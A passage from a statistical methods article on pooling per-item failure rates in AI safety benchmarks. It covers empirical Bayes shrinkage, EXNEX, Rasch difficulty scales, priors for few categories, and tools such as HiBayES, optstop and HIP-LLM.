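3. In the second half, average the squared differences between observed and predicted rates, and subtract $s^2$. The result is the estimate of $A$, or zero if it is negative.
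4. Apply the formula to the items in the second half.
5. Swap the halves and repeat.

The split protects against a poor prediction. If the model predicts badly on items it has not seen, the estimate of $A$ rises and the formula gives more weight to each item's own trials. Ignatiadis and Wager prove that, under fairly general conditions, their method improves on both the raw rates and the predictions alone, even if the true rates are not normally distributed around the prediction.

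Learning the prediction adds error, which for a linear regression is roughly proportional to the number of covariates divided by the number of items. That ratio is 0.6% for the 35 text features that Broadwater and Broadwater computed for 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts, but 10% for a regression that fits a separate average to every ten-item category. More flexible predictions can add far more error. If the evaluator knows only that the failure rate changes smoothly with ten covariates, halving the extra error takes 64 times as many items in the worst case.

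The usual estimate of $s^2$ is zero for an item with no failures, so the formula would leave that item's rate at zero. A beta prior avoids the problem. If the prediction counts as much as $M$ trials, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{M\,m(z_i) + x_i}{M + n_i}.$$

Suppose $M$ is 5 and the AI model passes all five trials on each of two prompts. If the regression predicts failure rates of 20% and 1% for these prompts, the pooled estimates are 10% and 0.5%.

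This method underestimates the failure rate on items that are dangerous for reasons the covariates don't capture. If a prompt looks harmless but the model often fails on it, the regression pulls its estimate toward the lower rate for harmless prompts.

Greenshtein and Ritov add that the most accurate prediction isn't always the best one to pool toward. They discuss a version for normal measurements that subtracts the prediction, applies a flexible empirical Bayes method to what is left, and adds the prediction back. The error then depends on the whole distribution of the leftovers, and not just on their variance. Leftovers in two tight clusters far apart, for example, can be easier to estimate than leftovers with a smaller variance but no clusters. Choosing the regression by least squares, as most analysts would, is therefore not optimal in general. (The subtraction doesn't work directly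 for failure counts, because a count minus a prediction no longer has a binomial distribution.)

### Letting an odd category opt out

A multilevel model pulls every category toward the others, including one that has nothing in common with them. Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues addressed this problem in 2016 for early clinical trials with several groups of patients. Their model, usually called *exchangeable–nonexchangeable* or EXNEX, gives each group some probability of not belonging with the rest.

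For a benchmark, the inputs are the category results, a prior probability $\pi_k$ that category $k$ belongs with the others, and a wide prior to use if it does not. Let $f_1$ be the probability density of the category's observed average if it belongs, and $f_0$ the density if it doesn't. After the trials, the probability that it belongs is

$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k\, f_1(\bar{y}_k)}{\pi_k\, f_1(\bar{y}_k) + (1-\pi_k)\, f_0(\bar{y}_k)}.$$

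The estimated category average combines the multilevel estimate, with weight $\pi_k'$, and the estimate from the wide prior, with weight $1-\pi_k'$. The item estimates then shrink toward the category average as before.

Suppose the other categories have true averages around 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Another category's observed average has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that this category belongs with the others. If it doesn't, the evaluator considers every true average from 0% to 100% equally likely.

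| Observed average | Multilevel estimate | Probability of belonging | EXNEX estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.9% | 89% | 6.2% |
| 12% | 7.2% | 63% | 9.0% |
| 15% | 8.1% | 19% | 13.7% |
| 25% | 11.2% | about 0% | 25% |

The multilevel model's estimate for the last category is less than half the observed rate. EXNEX leaves that rate unchanged but still almost fully pools the category whose rate is 8%.

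EXNEX has trouble with small categories because they have too little data to give strong evidence that they are different. If the standard error were 6 points instead of 3, a category with an observed average of 15% would still have a 64% chance of belonging, and its estimate would be about 9%. The result also depends on the width of the alternative prior. If the evaluator had considered only averages from 0% to 50% for an odd category, the probability of belonging for the category in the 12% row would fall from 63% to 46%. A very wide prior makes the model less likely to treat a category as different, even though it may look like a cautious choice.

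### Too few categories to learn the spread

Every multilevel model needs an estimate of how much the categories differ, and the number of categories limits how precise that estimate can be. Even if the evaluator knew each category's true average, a variance estimated from $K$ categories would have a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. This is 34% for 18 categories, 100% for three and 141% for two. If the averages have an observed standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 5 to 63 points with three difficulty levels and about 7.5 to 15 points with 18 categories.

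More items per category, or more trials per item, can't bring the relative error below this limit. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, encountered the same problem with *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. They studied how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank the underlying models, which depends on how much a change of scaffold favors some models over others. Each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's ranking by at most 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hardy and colleagues therefore also fitted all nine benchmarks together, with 13 scaffolds in total, and used priors to keep the variance estimates stable. They point out that such priors can produce an estimate where the data provide little information, but can't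 replace the missing comparisons.

With few groups, the prior on the spread between them can determine the result. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a package for multilevel Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The prior for the standard deviation between the two domains is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. This puts a 95% probability on a standard deviation below 0.2, or about 5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, a much larger difference than the prior made likely. The prior did not visibly distort these estimates, because the thousands of answers outweighed it.

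The prior would matter in a small evaluation. Suppose the model had answered 50 questions in each domain, with 24 correct in one and 42 in the other. By my calculation, this prior would shrink the gap between the domains from 36 points to about 7, while a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 would leave a gap of about 30 points. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting a model, which would expose the problem. An evaluator with two or three groups should also fit the model with several priors for the spread and report how much the estimates change.

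### Difficulty as a scale

Difficulty labels such as easy, medium and hard have an order, which a model with three exchangeable groups ignores. Sorting items into three bins also treats an item just above a boundary like the hardest item in the benchmark. *Item response theory*, a family of methods from educational testing, puts difficulty on a continuous scale instead. Its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives each AI model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b_i$. If a pass is a safe response, the probability of a failure is

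$$q_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta-b_i}}.$$

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built such scales for refusing harmful requests, avoiding needless refusals, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user's false claims. They ran nine reference models 40 times on every item and estimated the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. To test a new model, they keep the difficulties fixed and estimate only its ability.

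Once the ability is known, the formula predicts a failure rate for every item. If the new model has an ability of 2, the predicted rate is 27% for a prompt of difficulty 1 and 1.8% for a prompt of difficulty −2. These predictions use only the reference models' behavior and one number about the new model, so they miss any prompt on which the new model is unusually weak. An evaluator can allow for this by using $q_i$ as the prediction $m(z_i)$ in the beta formula. If the prediction counts as five trials and the new model passes five real trials on each prompt, the estimates are 13% and 0.9%.

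Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same model in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* to estimate item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For the benchmarks that don't involve agents, they ran 12 language models up to 32 times per item. They argue that an item's average failure rate is a poor measure of difficulty because it ignores how capable the failing models are. This is a good reason to use the Rasch model when different models have attempted different items. But when every model attempts every item equally often, two items with the same average failure rate also get the same Rasch difficulty, whichever models failed. Even then, the fitted scale can predict how a model of a different ability will do.

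#### Human labels

Difficulty labels written by people can be a poor guide to which questions models find hard. NIST fitted a related statistical model to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The question writers had labeled each question as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students or suitable for experts. The median estimated difficulty was almost the same for all three labels, and the estimates varied most within the group labeled easiest. Subject was more informative, since the models found chemistry questions harder than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, and that the labels may be wrong even for people.

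#### Difficulty estimated from the same trials

Pooling can give wrong estimates when difficulty labels are derived from the trials themselves, as an evaluator who distrusts human labels might do. Suppose 1,000 items all have a failure rate of 20% and get five trials each. About 328 of them never fail, so the evaluator labels those easy and the rest hard. The observed failure rate is then 0% for the easy group and 30% for the hard group. Within each group, the observed rates vary no more than binomial noise would explain, so pooling estimates 0% for every easy item and 30% for every hard item. Without the labels, pooling would have given the correct 20% for all 1,000.

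The label contains no new information, but the analysis treats it as independent evidence. Wang and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it takes the difficulties from other models' trials. With only one AI model, the evaluator can derive the labels from one batch of trials and estimate failure rates from another. A multilevel model that treats each item's difficulty as unknown also avoids the problem, since it uses every trial once. But with only one AI model, that difficulty is just the item's failure rate on another scale, so it doesn't help predict the failure rate.

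Wang and colleagues' scale also has a limitation for safety work. They keep an item only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, because other items are of little use for measuring a model's ability. This filter removes items that every reference model passes or fails every time, whose difficulty can't be estimated from the data. But it also removes any prompt that all nine models fail 5% of the time, which a safety evaluator may badly want to know about.

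### What current tools report

Current tools for evaluators mostly use multilevel models to estimate group averages, even when the model also contains a rate for each item.

| Tool | Main output | Item failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| HiBayES | Averages for models and domains, effects of settings | In the agent model, but not reported |
| optstop | Average for each group of items | From the item's own trials only |
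| HIP-LLM | Reliability of subdomains, domains and the whole system | Not an output |

#### HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues keep one response per question in their two question-and-answer benchmark examples, which is too few to show how much success rates vary between questions.

In their third example, four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, with ten repeats per task and various amounts of reasoning effort. Across the 11,650 results, a model usually either passed a task every time or failed it every time. Luettgau and colleagues compared two statistical models of these data. In the binomial model, tasks can differ in difficulty, but only by the same amount for every AI model. The beta-binomial model also gives each combination of AI model, task and setting its own success rate, and it fitted the data better.

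In the beta-binomial version, a regression on the AI model, difficulty level, reasoning effort and task sets the prior's mean, and another parameter sets how many trials the prior counts for. This is the beta formula given above with the mean and the trial count estimated together, so the fitted model also gives a pooled rate for each task. Luettgau and colleagues instead report the effect of reasoning effort at each difficulty level. More effort helped o3-mini at every level, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

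They call two models' averages equivalent if the narrower of the two 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule needs care with small groups, because a model tested on ten items has an interval so wide that it could easily contain the other model's, even if their true averages are very different.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares multilevel models from the HiBayES package with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of resampling. On an agent benchmark, the multilevel models' estimates of the effects of reasoning changed a quarter as much with the amount of data as the estimates from resampling by cluster. This stability helps in small evaluations, but a strong prior can also make an estimate stable when it is wrong.

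#### optstop

The package optstop, from *Knowing When to Stop*, uses a multilevel model while an evaluation is running. The evaluator divides the work into groups, such as one model on one task at one difficulty level, and stops testing a group when the 97% interval for its average is narrower than a chosen width, or when further trials have almost stopped narrowing it. The method requires random item order and exchangeability within each group. If difficulty varies systematically within a group, the paper recommends finer groups, which need more trials to reach the same precision.

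The paper tests the package in nine settings with about 200 items and ten planned trials per item. Stopping early would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where scores are either right or wrong, it would have removed 59% to 84% of the trials.

These reduced runs give worse estimates of each item's failure rate. With right-or-wrong scoring, they averaged between about 1.6 and 4 trials per item. With continuous scores, they had only 54 to 142 trials for 200 items, which left many items untested. That is enough to estimate a group average if the items are exchangeable, but a dangerous item could be among those left untested.

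The intervals may also be too narrow. In a simulation with right-or-wrong scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true group average only about 80% of the time. The package also keeps every item's modeled success rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, so it can't return a group failure rate below 1 in 400.

The package has a safeguard for rare events, but it applies only when the estimated score is below 1%. In that case, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. This suits an evaluator looking for a rare success at a dangerous task. But if a safe response counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that fails once in 200 trials scores 99.5%, and the safeguard doesn't apply. A safety evaluator should therefore count failures as 1 and safe responses as 0.

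#### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a model that pools subdomains within a domain, such as Python and C++ within coding, but treats domains such as coding and law as independent. HIP-LLM uses a set of priors instead of one and produces a posterior distribution for each.

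A simple beta example shows the idea, although HIP-LLM's calculation is more complicated. Suppose an evaluator believes that a category's average failure rate is between 1% and 20%, and gives that belief the weight of ten trials. After five trials without a failure, the estimate lies between 0.7% and 13%. After 50, it lies between 0.2% and 3.3%. The width of the range shows how much the answer still depends on the prior, which a single estimate would hide. A range is especially useful for estimating the spread between categories when there are only a few of them, because the data can't determine that spread.

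HiBayES uses informative priors for the spread between groups, as the example with 50 questions per domain shows, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe its priors as non-informative.

HIP-LLM also weights each domain and subdomain by how often users will need it, and predicts the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. Suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks in one category and 10% in another. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of both, the average failure rate is 5.5%, and the model has about a 0.35% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. If 95% of real use falls in the first category, the average failure rate falls to 1.45% and the chance rises to about 23%. This calculation assumes that tasks are independent draws from the expected pattern of use, each in a new session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore exclude agents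 that carry memory from one task to the next.
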